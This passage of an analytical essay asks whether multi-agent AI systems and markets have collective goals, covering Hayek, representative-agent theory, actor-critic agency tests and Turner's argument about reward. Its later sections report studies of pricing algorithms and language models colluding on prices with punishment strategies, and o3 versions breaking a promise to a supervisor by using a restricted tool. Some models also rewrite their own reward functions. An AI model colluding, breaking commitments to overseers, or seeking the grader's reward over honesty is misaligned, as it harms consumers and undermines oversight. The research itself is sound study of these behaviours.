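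A commenter in *Drexler on AI Risk* asks whether the point about Pareto optimality still holds for agents that follow functional decision theory. Such an agent reasons that an exact copy of itself will make the same choice it does, so two copies can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they will not. The question is relevant to self-play because the opponent is a copy. But basic self-play computes each update against a frozen copy, so it treats the opponent's choice as independent, just as it would if the two players were unrelated.

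Drexler's claim is also weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. He holds that systems of rational agents *need not* maximize a utility function, so some may. His report also lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

### Hayek's order without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek took a similar position on markets half a century earlier. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (1968), he complains that the word "economy" has two meanings. A household or firm is an economy in the strict sense, because it arranges its resources to serve a single ranked set of ends. A national economy connects many households and firms, each with its own ranking, and can serve their conflicting ends without having any of its own. Hayek proposed calling it a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that means both to exchange and to turn from enemy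 into friend.

In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek compares such an order to iron filings scattered on a sheet of paper above a magnet. Each filing responds to the magnet and to the other filings, and together they form a pattern with a predictable general shape, although nobody placed them. People in a market likewise respond to prices and local circumstances that no one person knows in full. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), Hayek adds that the market reconciles competing ends without ensuring that the more important ones come first. Water may go to one person's swimming pool before another's vegetables without anyone having ranked the two uses.

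Hayek denies that such an order has a purpose because people did not deliberately create it. Engineers deliberately create GANs, so his argument does not directly apply to them. But Hayek allows for an intermediate case, in which someone imposes rules on the elements and lets an order form. His example in *Kinds of Order in Society* is a crystal, which a chemist can grow by creating the right conditions but not by putting each molecule in its place. Similarly, the designer of a GAN chooses the losses and the networks but not the images it generates.

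*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) makes a related distinction for markets that contain learning agents. Each agent has its own objective, while a designer declares the market's objective. For example, it could be the accuracy of the market's prices minus the cost of running it, on condition that no human participant does worse than some reference level. The designer chooses the market's rules to serve this objective, and the agents adapt to the rules in pursuit of their own. On this account, a GAN's purpose of imitating the data belongs to the people who built it.

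That answer depends on what counts as having a goal. If being designed to produce a result is enough, as it is for a thermostat, then the GAN has a goal too. To reject this conclusion, a defender of the market view must hold that the purpose belongs only to the designer, and must say the same about the thermostat.

Hayek does grant markets a limited kind of direction. He writes that competition brings a market as close as any known method can to making everything it produces at the lowest possible cost. But many combinations of goods meet that standard, and it does not favour one over another.

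### When many consumers behave like one

Whether a market behaves like a single agent is partly a mathematical question. Economists often assume that if every consumer has consistent preferences and buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, their combined purchases are those of one "representative" consumer who also has consistent preferences. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this assumption has no sound justification.

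His main evidence is a set of results from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu. They concern an economy in which people arrive with goods and exchange them at given prices. A person's excess demand is what he or she wants to have at those prices minus what he or she already owns. When everyone's excess demand is added up, three properties of the individual case survive:

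- The total changes continuously as prices change.
- The total has a value of zero at any prices, because nobody spends more than his or her goods are worth.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

No other property of individual demand is guaranteed to carry over to the total. Debreu proved that any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some economy of well-behaved consumers, provided that no price is too close to zero. Total demand can therefore violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a basic consistency requirement. The axiom says that a consumer who picks one bundle when a second is affordable must not later pick the second when the first is affordable.

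Two consumers who are each consistent can together make choices that no single consistent consumer could make. Suppose Anna owns ten loaves of bread and always eats two loaves with each cheese, while Ben owns ten cheeses and always eats two cheeses with each loaf. When bread and cheese both cost 1, their combined purchases are 10 loaves and 10 cheeses. If the price of bread rises to 2, Anna becomes richer and buys 8 loaves and 4 cheeses, while Ben buys 2.5 loaves and 5 cheeses, for a total of 10.5 loaves and 9 cheeses. This new bundle would have cost 19.5 at the old prices, when they had 20 to spend and chose the old bundle instead. The old bundle costs 30 at the new prices, which is exactly what they now have to spend, but they choose the new one.

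This happens because a change in prices also moves income between people with different tastes. Kirman reports that he and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that total demand can be just as badly behaved when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Differences between people can even make total demand better behaved. Werner Hildenbrand showed that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, total demand for every good falls as its price rises, which is not always true of a single consumer's demand. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, people's preferences are so spread out that total demand is well behaved even if nobody maximizes anything, as long as everyone stays within budget.

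These findings support the market view's claim that the parts can have goals when the whole has none. But the parts may lack goals even if the whole behaves in an orderly way, so the view's claim that the players have goals needs separate evidence.

Even when a group acts like one consistent consumer, its members may not want what that consumer appears to want. Kirman describes an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, in which two people receive fixed shares of total income and their combined purchases always match those of a representative consumer. Yet there are two situations, a and b, such that the representative prefers a while both people prefer b. This is possible because the representative ranks total quantities of goods, regardless of who gets them. For the market view, the example shows that predicting a group's choices correctly is not the same as knowing what its members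 want. It is weaker as an argument against group goals, since someone who attributes goals to the whole system can reply that the pair has a preference that neither person shares.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask the stricter question of whether a representative can have preferences of the same kind as the people represented. They measure a group's welfare by a weighted average of its members' utilities. When each member receives a separate amount of goods, they require the representative's utility from the average amount to equal the members' average utility. They prove that this is possible only if utility rises linearly with the amount received. This condition rules out almost every utility function that economists use, including any in which an extra unit is worth less to someone who already has more.

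The conditions are looser when everyone shares the same outcome, but some common cases still don't meet them. Suppose two people share a reward, and each person's risk aversion does not depend on its size. On a standard scale, where zero means indifference to risk, one person is at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. A representative who gives equal weight to their utilities is at 0.76 when the reward is 0.01, at 0.5 when it is 1 and at 0.24 when it is 100. The representative becomes less risk-averse as the reward grows, although neither person does.

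The pair can still have a goal under this result, because the weighted average of their utilities is a single function that the pair could consistently maximize. Jackson and Yariv point out that if members share an outcome and the only requirement is that utilities be concave (roughly, that each extra unit adds no more than the last), a representative always exists. They rule out only the assumption that a group's preferences must look like those of its members.

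### Markets that do follow one function

Some markets behave as if they were minimizing a single function. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, compare two models of competition that differ in whether firms can influence prices. In a Fisher market, firms spend limited budgets on a fixed supply of goods, and each firm is so small that it treats prices as given. Under the rule the paper studies, each firm receives a share of each good in every round, in proportion to what it spent on that good. It then divides its next round's spending in proportion to the value it received from each good. A firm with a budget of 2 that got a value of 3 from computing power and 1 from storage will next spend 1.5 on computing power and 0.5 on storage.

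Cheung and colleagues prove that this rule is a form of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, on a single bowl-shaped function of all the firms' spending. No firm computes this function or needs to know that it exists. If every firm starts by spending something on every good, the market approaches the function's lowest point, which is a Pareto optimal market equilibrium. The gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of rounds.

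Their other model is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and are large enough to affect the price. In the simplest version, two firms divide a fixed revenue of 1 according to their shares of total output, and each pays a cost of 1 per unit produced. If both always produce the same amount x, a gradient step of size η changes it to

x + η(1/(4x) − 1).

The equilibrium is at x = 0.25. But with a step size of 0.75 and a start at 0.30, output goes to 0.18, 0.50, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.35, with no sign of settling. Cheung and colleagues prove that training at this step size or above is chaotic, meaning that some pairs of runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. They explain that when all firms use their influence on the price at once, they drive it up and down without control.

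This duopoly is a smooth market. The two revenue shares always add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each turns them into a zero-sum payment without changing any gradient, and each firm's production cost depends only on its own output. The game has no potential, because the two firms' outputs affect each other's gradients with opposite signs except when the outputs are equal. The missing potential does not cause the chaos, since with small enough steps the two equal firms would approach 0.25 and stop. The chaotic runs therefore show that overly large steps can wreck joint training, but they are not separate evidence that markets lack a goal.

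A GAN resembles the duopoly more than the Fisher market. Its generator faces a single discriminator, and every change in one alters the other's gradient, so neither is small enough to treat its environment as fixed. A large self-play population comes closer to price-taking, since no member has much effect on the average opponent. But small individual influence does not guarantee a common objective, because a large population that plays rock-paper-scissors can still cycle.

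Wentworth's essay *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* instead compares competitive markets to the inside of a single neural network. In its example, one company makes ethylene from natural gas, another makes plastic from the ethylene, and a third makes food containers from the plastic. If one more kilogram of plastic yields four more containers, a container maker that takes prices as given will buy plastic until a kilogram costs as much as four containers. If one more kilogram of ethylene yields half a kilogram of plastic, a kilogram of ethylene will cost as much as two containers. Each input's price, measured in containers, is the number of containers that one more unit would add, found by multiplying the yields back along the chain.

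Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients in a neural network, passes derivatives back from layer to layer in the same way. Companies that care only about their own profits thus compute the gradient of the whole chain's output without knowing it. The match holds for price-taking companies at equilibrium. The essay claims, but does not derive, that markets away from equilibrium perform an unusual kind of gradient descent. The supply chain also has a single final product, so the output of the whole can be measured. A GAN has two opposing losses, so there is no corresponding quantity whose derivatives could pass from one player to the other.

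The best-known argument that markets optimize something is the first welfare theorem, which states that the equilibrium of an idealized competitive market is Pareto optimal. Jackson and Yariv note that if utilities are concave, every Pareto optimal allocation maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities. A competitive equilibrium therefore maximizes a single function, but the weights in that function depend on the equilibrium itself, and so on who owned what at the start. They describe the result of trading and do not guide it. Kirman adds that if an imaginary consumer is constructed to fit one equilibrium, there is no reason to expect it to fit the next one after a change of policy.

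The theorem also doesn't establish whether the market will reach its equilibrium. *Agentic Markets* (2025) argues that this is now the more important question for markets of learning programs. For a zero-sum GAN, the theorem's conclusion would be trivial anyway, because one player can gain only if the other loses. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, including one in which the generator produces only noise.

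The firms in a Fisher market and the companies in a supply chain also have separate aims, so these examples weaken any general argument that a whole has no goal because its parts have separate aims. Whether a particular training setup follows one function depends on how its players' updates affect each other, not on whether it is called a market. The symmetry test for a potential checks those effects directly.

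### Where the players' goals come from

The market view also needs the players to have goals, but traders get their goals differently from players in a training process. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models buy and sell under an instruction to maximize profit. A buyer who values an item at 10 and pays 7 for it earns 3. The researchers do not tell the traders the equilibrium price, but each trader has its goal before the first offer and could pursue the same goal in another market.

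A GAN's generator starts with random parameters and gains all its abilities through joint training, but a programmer chooses its loss beforehand. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) studies an intermediate case. Each power producer in its model has a fixed formula for profit, set from outside the market, which subtracts the cost of generating electricity from the income it earns. The producer learns how to bid from its own experience in the market, while its competitors are also learning and changing.

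The smooth-market analysis of Balduzzi and colleagues does not by itself establish that a trained player has goals. Its rational firm changes its parameters because it forecasts a higher profit, which describes the process that updates a player rather than the trained player. A finished generator turns random noise into images and makes no forecasts about a discriminator. A finished StarCraft program still chooses moves, and it may choose them in order to win, but showing this requires evidence from the program's own behaviour or internal workings.

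Even the goals of the updating processes depend on the game more than a trader's goals depend on a market. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike firms, do not maximize profit and usually buy things because they value them more than the money they cost. This is why both sides can gain from a trade and why Hayek could treat people's ends as independent of the market. Anna would still want her bread and cheese if the market closed. A discriminator's updating process has no independent end, because without a generator there would be no fakes for it to detect.

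## The view that the whole can have a goal that no part has

Many AI systems consist of parts with narrow jobs that matter only in combination. A discriminator, for example, has a task only because a generator exists. The whole system may pursue something that none of its parts pursues. If so, showing that the parts have separate goals does not settle whether the whole has a goal of its own.

### The actor-critic puzzle

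The standard example is the actor-critic system from the first section. The critic's only goal is to make accurate predictions, and the actor's only goal is to get high predictions from the critic. Yet people who train these systems expect the whole system to earn as much reward as possible.

Kenton and colleagues report that the researcher Paul Christiano used this mismatch to object to incentive analysis, a method that uses a diagram of causes and effects to find out what an agent has reason to influence. In practice, an actor-critic system steers both the state of the world and the reward, but the analysis can conclude that it has no incentive to influence either. This happens when the diagram shows the critic as the only agent and the actor as a device that follows its advice, which seems a reasonable way to draw the system. The critic's payoff in this diagram is −(R − Y)², where R is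 the reward and Y is the prediction for the chosen action.

Kenton and colleagues blame the diagram, which leaves out an agent. Their method looks for policies that change when the effects of actions change. It finds two agents, a critic that responds when actions start to lead to different states and an actor that responds to this only through the critic's predictions. They also draw a simpler diagram with a single agent that maximizes reward, and describe it as accurate but less detailed. They do not explain what makes it accurate, or how to tell whether the same simplification would work for another pair of players.

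### Two models of the same system

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument with a test that compares two models. The low-level model contains every player. It includes what happens (the action, the resulting state, the prediction and the reward) and the rules, or mechanisms, that determine each of these. The chance of a reward in each state is a mechanism, and so is a player's policy. Policies can depend on other mechanisms, because a player that wants a high payoff will choose differently if its choices have different effects. A policy counts as an agent's if it is best-response rational, meaning that, whatever the other mechanisms are, it maximizes the expected value of some utility.

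The high-level model has fewer parts. For the actor-critic system, it contains one agent that chooses the action and has the reward as its utility, and it leaves out the critic and its predictions. A translation matches quantities and interventions in one model to those in the other. An intervention sets one or more mechanisms by hand, for example by changing how often a state brings a reward.

The group counts as one agent if, once the players in each model settle into equilibrium, everything that appears in both models has the same probabilities in each. This must hold when nobody intervenes and after every intervention that the translation covers. A stricter version also requires every possible intervention on the high-level model to have a counterpart in the low-level one.

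Suppose a reward follows with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the accurate predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. An agent that maximized reward directly would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in the strict version of the test, the actor and critic together match that agent's choices for all such probabilities. The actor alone would not pass, because it would go on choosing action 1 if the experimenter froze the critic before swapping the rewards.

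The proof assumes a critic that predicts correctly even for actions the actor does not take. But the critic's payoff depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. With the original rewards, a critic could predict 0.26 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. The actor would then choose action 0, and the critic's prediction for that action would be correct. Neither could gain by changing alone, yet the pair would miss the better action. Whether a real actor-critic system behaves like one reward-maximizing agent therefore depends partly on how thoroughly it tries actions that look unpromising.

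### What the test can rule out

Any behaviour fits an agent that is indifferent to everything, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A player that shows rock whatever the payoffs are is trivial. The condition is weak, because a player that changed its policy for no reason would still meet it, with indifference as its utility. A system should count as having a goal only if the utility also explains how its behaviour changes, as reward does for the actor-critic pair.

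The condition is more useful for showing that a group is not a non-trivial agent. Proposition 16 of their paper states that a group whose members have fixed policies that never respond to other mechanisms cannot be one under any high-level model that passes the strict test. For example, if someone changes the payoffs of a game played by a team of frozen networks, no network changes its policy, so the team's policy does not change either.

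The proposition also assumes that the high-level model doesn't merge situations that the agent's members distinguish. Suppose a frozen network turns left at a red light and right at a blue one, but the high-level model records only that a light was on. If blue lights replace red ones, the network will seem to have adopted a new policy, and so can look like an agent, although it is still following the old policy.

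Frozen networks can still react to what they observe, as a chess program reacts to its opponent's moves. The proposition covers only changes to the mechanisms, so how it applies depends on what the model treats as a mechanism and what as an observation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables a model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their method can find an agent in one version of a model and none in an essentially identical one.

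### Countries as agents

The framework also allows for degrees of collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country will pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Interventions lower a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The high-level model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes in citizens' tastes translate into changes in the countries' utilities. The researchers then compared its predictions for 500 new interventions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels without any intervention.

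| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their utilities, payments make honesty their best strategy, and the country chooses the level q with the highest total utility. If one of two citizens loses (q − 2)² and the other loses (q − 6)², the country chooses 4. Neither citizen wants 4 most, so the country pursues a goal that no citizen has. Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that VCG would pass, because a sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility. Median voting is not guaranteed to pass. It chooses the middle preference, so the country always does what some citizen wants, though not always the same citizen. Under the random dictator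 rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

The low errors may show that the outcomes are predictable more than that the countries are agents. For each intervention, the network outputs one number per country, and the other parameters stay fixed. Some choice of those five numbers will reproduce any five pollution levels, so any voting rule that turns tastes into pollution in a regular way could score well. The random dictator rule scores badly because the dictator is chosen at random, even though a country with a given dictator acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility. A stricter test would make each country's utility depend only on its own citizens and check whether the country responds to foreign pollution as that utility predicts.

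### Shared goals and ways of reasoning

The two players in the first section share a goal but can get stuck at 0 when 1 would be better for both. They fail the test because the pair has two equilibria, while a single agent making both choices has only one, so the two models don't match. The method of Kenton and colleagues gives the opposite result for shared goals. When they apply it to a human and a robot with the same utility, it assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as a mistake.

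Jørgensen and colleagues show that the stuck pair would pass if its members reasoned differently, even with the same goals. Under first-mover rationality, each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. The best reply is to match that choice, so each player expects a payoff of 2 from choosing 1 and a payoff of 1 from choosing 0, and chooses 1. Basic self-play, with its frozen opponents, does not train players to reason this way. First-mover reasoning is more plausible for programs that know they face a copy or can read each other's parameters.

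The framework does not cover the course of training, but it can represent players that only approximately maximize their payoffs, as networks trained by gradient updates do. For large networks, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest analysing a simpler game in which choosing an entire policy counts as a single move.

### A GAN and a pair of opponents

Jørgensen and colleagues do not apply their test to GANs or to zero-sum opponents, but it is easy to apply in simple cases, such as a GAN whose discriminator is always the best possible one for the current generator. The high-level model leaves out the discriminator and has a single agent, which chooses the distribution of generated images. The agent's utility rises as the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real data falls. The interventions change the real data, for example by replacing photographs of cats with photographs of dogs. The discriminator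 then learns to reject cats, and the generator changes until it produces dogs in the right proportions. The single agent would do the same, so this ideal GAN passes the test. If someone froze the discriminator before the data changed, no training signal would push the generator to stop producing cats.

When the generator can match the data perfectly, the test can't show which measure of distance the pair reduces, because every sensible measure is lowest at a perfect match. The difference shows up when the generator's options are limited. Suppose the real data contain two images equally often, and the generator can either produce only one of them, or produce each 20 percent of the time and a fake the other 60 percent. The divergence is about 0.22 for the first option and 0.27 for the second, so the ideal GAN will end up with the first and leave out one of the real images. A single network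 trained to give the real data as high a probability as possible would end up with the second, because the first gives one real image a probability of zero.

Treating evenly matched opponents in a zero-sum game as a single agent with a goal does not help predict what they do. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 point from the other if the coins agree and loses 1 point if they differ. At equilibrium both players choose at random, so all four combinations occur equally often. A single agent controlling both coins would let all four occur only if it were indifferent between them, and that indifference would not predict any particular combination.

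The pair responds to interventions, but not as one agent would. If a match on heads pays 3 instead of 1, then at equilibrium both players show heads only a third of the time, so the combination with the larger prize falls from one round in four to one in nine. A single agent controlling both players would choose that combination every time if it cared about the matcher's payoff, and would never allow a match if it cared about the opponent's.

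This model can also drop one player, as the other models drop the critic and the discriminator. Dropping the opponent leaves an agent that maximizes the payoff the matcher can guarantee itself, and dropping the matcher leaves an agent that maximizes the payoff the opponent can guarantee itself. These goals conflict, so neither is a goal of the pair.

The GAN's goal is open to a similar complaint because it serves one player at the other's expense. The test does show that the generator follows the data only because the discriminator does. But an ideal generator that matches the data gets the best result it can guarantee against any discriminator, while the discriminator gets its worst. The actor-critic pair avoids this problem because the critic loses nothing when the actor earns reward.

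Opponents can also produce a regular result together without aiming at it. Two strong chess programs, for example, usually draw. Suppose the rules changed so that a draw counted as a win for Black. A pair with the goal of drawing would keep drawing, but two separate players retrained under the new rules would not, because White would have to take risks to avoid a draw.

### What a group agent needs on the inside

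In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than a behavioural test, which does not specify what goes on inside a group. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarize their account, a group is an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share any beliefs or desires.

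Behaving like one agent is not enough to meet these conditions. The previous section described two people whose combined purchases always match those of a single consumer, even though this imaginary consumer can prefer a situation that both of them like less. The pair passes a behavioural test, but nothing in it records the group's supposed preference or uses it to make a decision. A country that votes by VCG does both, because it adds up its citizens' reports and acts on the total. The actor-critic pair also does both. The critic's predictions represent what each action will bring, and because they predict reward, they also move the actor to choose one action over another.

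*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's account to groups of advanced AI systems. It suggests that a fully automated corporation could have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. Designers could build such groups deliberately, but the paper holds that the groups might also emerge from markets for AI services. Drexler expected systems of this kind to differ from a single agent, so the possibility challenges the market view in the case where it seems strongest.

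### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Competing firms that let software set their prices provide an experimental case. When there are only a few sellers, each can gain in the short run by undercutting the others. If they all do, prices fall to the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A single owner of all the firms would instead charge the monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' combined profit.

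Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which every firm set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table estimating the present and future profit from each price, given all the firms' prices in the previous round. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After every round, the program adjusted the entry it had just used. It chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on its estimates. The programs knew nothing about the market beforehand and could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and in nearly all of them the programs eventually went 100,000 rounds without either one's strategy changing.

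The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though rarely as much as a monopolist would. On a scale where competitive profit is 0 percent and monopoly profit is 100 percent, two firms averaged between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, two firms reached 85 percent, three reached 64 percent and four reached 56 percent.

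The finished strategies included punishments. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round, the other cut its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable for the firm that made it in more than 95 percent of cases, typically costing it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

This learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. Language models, which do not need to train in the market first, reached high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, a model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round, then set a price. Its instructions were to maximize its own firm's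 long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The researchers ran 21 sessions with instructions that repeated the importance of profit and 21 with instructions that pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually raises sales. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but they were higher with the first set of instructions, which brought total profits close to the monopoly level.

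In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

Firms can also limit competition without setting prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave language models several products and let them choose how much of each to make. The models divided the market among themselves.

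### Whether joint profit is the group's goal

The best evidence for a group goal is that the programs return to high prices after a disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found that in 92 percent of sessions, the trained programs returned to their usual prices from every possible combination of starting prices, so their joint behaviour resembles that of a thermostat returning a room to its set temperature.

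The collective-agency test, however, depends on whether the firms respond to changes as a single owner would. After a forced price cut, a single owner would restore the old price at once, because every round at a lower price reduces profit. But after a small forced cut, the programs lowered both firms' prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as a punishment between separate firms, but it reduces their joint profit.

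Retraining the programs under different market conditions supports the same conclusion. A single owner of four firms would still earn the full monopoly profit, but the programs' share of it fell as the number of firms rose. When one firm has lower costs, a single owner would shift sales to it, but the programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gains. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, profits were 71 percent of the way to the monopoly level, down from 85 percent with equal costs. Calvano and colleagues conclude that unequal costs did not make it harder for the programs to coordinate but led them to a solution that does not maximize total profit.

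A different joint goal, one that also rewards an even division, might explain the results with unequal costs, but not why the programs earned little more than competitive profits when they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. Demand is the same in every round, so a single owner could choose the best prices without remembering the past or planning ahead. The high prices depended on each firm's ability to punish the other and on its concern for its own later profits.

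The language models' notes suggest a similar explanation. Fish and colleagues reset finished sessions to an early round and replaced one model's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both changes erased the model's other notes, but their opposite effects show that the content of the new sentence mattered. A firm that keeps its price high for fear of a price war is protecting its own profit. Some pairs charged more than the monopoly price, which lowers total profit. When Fish and colleagues paired a model that had the first set of instructions with one that had the second, the model with the first set charged more but earned less.

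*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that pairing different language models leaves the average price level unchanged but affects which model sets the high price, whether the market settles and which firm collects the extra profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents generally weaken high pricing. Differences in model size are an exception, because a larger model can keep the price high while a smaller one follows. Instructions not to collude lowered average prices by about 29 percent. Changing the members' instructions could also change a real group's goal, so this last result is compatible with either view.

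The setup of the programs matters as much as their instructions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller takes every sale. Language models that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high when paired with each other. Prices moved towards the competitive level when both models saw only a summary of their own results and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 or 50 rounds. Both kinds of agent tried to earn profits for their own firm, but only the first kind could easily establish a high price and see whether the rival was keeping to it.

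Bichler and colleagues also tested seven conventional learning programs in every possible pairing. Of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB, 20 ended at the competitive level after ten million rounds. UCB favours prices that might still turn out to be very profitable, and it learns only from its own profits. Two UCB programs kept prices 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed, so their joint profit was close to the maximum. They were also much further from a Nash equilibrium than any other pair, so a firm could have gained a great deal in a given round by undercutting its rival. Joint profit was high because individual firms did not take opportunities to increase their own.

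## The view that a player's loss is not the player's goal

On both the market view and the collective-agency view, a player's goal follows from how its success is measured. A firm seeks profit because it earns profit, and a critic seeks accuracy because its payoff depends on it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, rejects this inference. A reward or a loss determines how training changes a network, but the trained network may pursue something else, or nothing. If so, players with a common objective could have goals that differ from it, and players with conflicting losses could still have definite goals.

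### Reward as a cause of change

The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of them, a network takes action a in situation s, a reward R follows, and training changes the parameters by

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to that action. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a larger reward makes a larger change. R appears only as a multiplier. The network need not observe it, predict it or represent it.

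Turner imagines a person who trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the system learns that the button causes these changes. Turner argues that it still has no reason to press the button itself, because training strengthened its tendencies to deal with trash, and pressing the button would turn it into a system that presses buttons instead of putting trash away.

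Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such systems are possible because reward can also strengthen thoughts about reward, as when someone eats pizza because they think it will be rewarding. Turner expects capable systems to care about reward to some degree, but not as their main aim.

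Turner argues that training favours whatever accompanies reward as strongly as it favours seeking reward, so favouring networks that get a lot of reward need not produce networks that seek it. For example, a system might get reward only for reaching a certain object that is also the only red thing in sight. It would get the same reward whether it sought reward, the object or red things, so training would not favour one of these goals over the others. The essay uses evolution as a counterexample to the principle that selecting for something produces systems that seek it, because evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes and people still use contraception.

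AlphaZero shows the same gap between formula and goal: no term in its loss rewards winning, yet it plays to win.

### Search, language models and the grader

AlphaZero is also the basis of a reply to Turner. Its search can look ahead to finished games, which the rules score directly, and the deeper it looks, the less its choices depend on the network's estimates. Go programs with this kind of search were known for giving up territory when ahead, because a safe win by a small margin counts as much as a large one. A program would play this way if it pursued the reward itself rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as captured stones. The counter-reply is that AlphaZero rarely searches to the end of a game, so most of its choices depend on a learned estimate, which could track something that happened to coincide with winning during training. The dispute matters less than it seems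 because Turner limits the argument to methods without a model of the environment to plan in.

Another reply concerns capable systems in general. A network with a good model of its situation can predict which action will bring reward. Choosing that action earns more reward than trying to complete the task whenever completing the task does not bring the most reward, so repeated updates should favour this policy. The reply assumes that the network already represents reward during training, since updates can only strengthen processing that occurs. A network that starts with random parameters and sees only a chessboard has no such representation. A language model does, because it was trained on text about rewards, graders and training before reinforcement learning began. Turner's essay mentions this case but does not analyse it.

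Evidence on this view comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its work.

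| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The influence of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also tended to grow in tests of coding style, where the documents put the grader in conflict with users or developers. The influence of the other authorities relative to each other changed little, so reinforcement learning had not just made the model more obedient to everyone.

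These results bear on a dispute in the online discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*. One side holds that trained models' odd behaviour consists of leftover habits that served them in training. The other side thinks the evidence increasingly contradicts this. Habits do explain some cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, points out that a model can learn to skip difficult software tests without ever considering what the grader rewards. But a fixed habit would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader reverse.

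The late version of o3 does not clearly meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. It finished a task when it broke its promise, so it never had to choose between reward and a completed task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else. When Anthropic's researchers led a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, it rewrote the function in well under 1 percent of trials. A model's stated reasoning isn't conclusive either. OpenAI describes a model that reasoned "we only care about grade for this conversation" but used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

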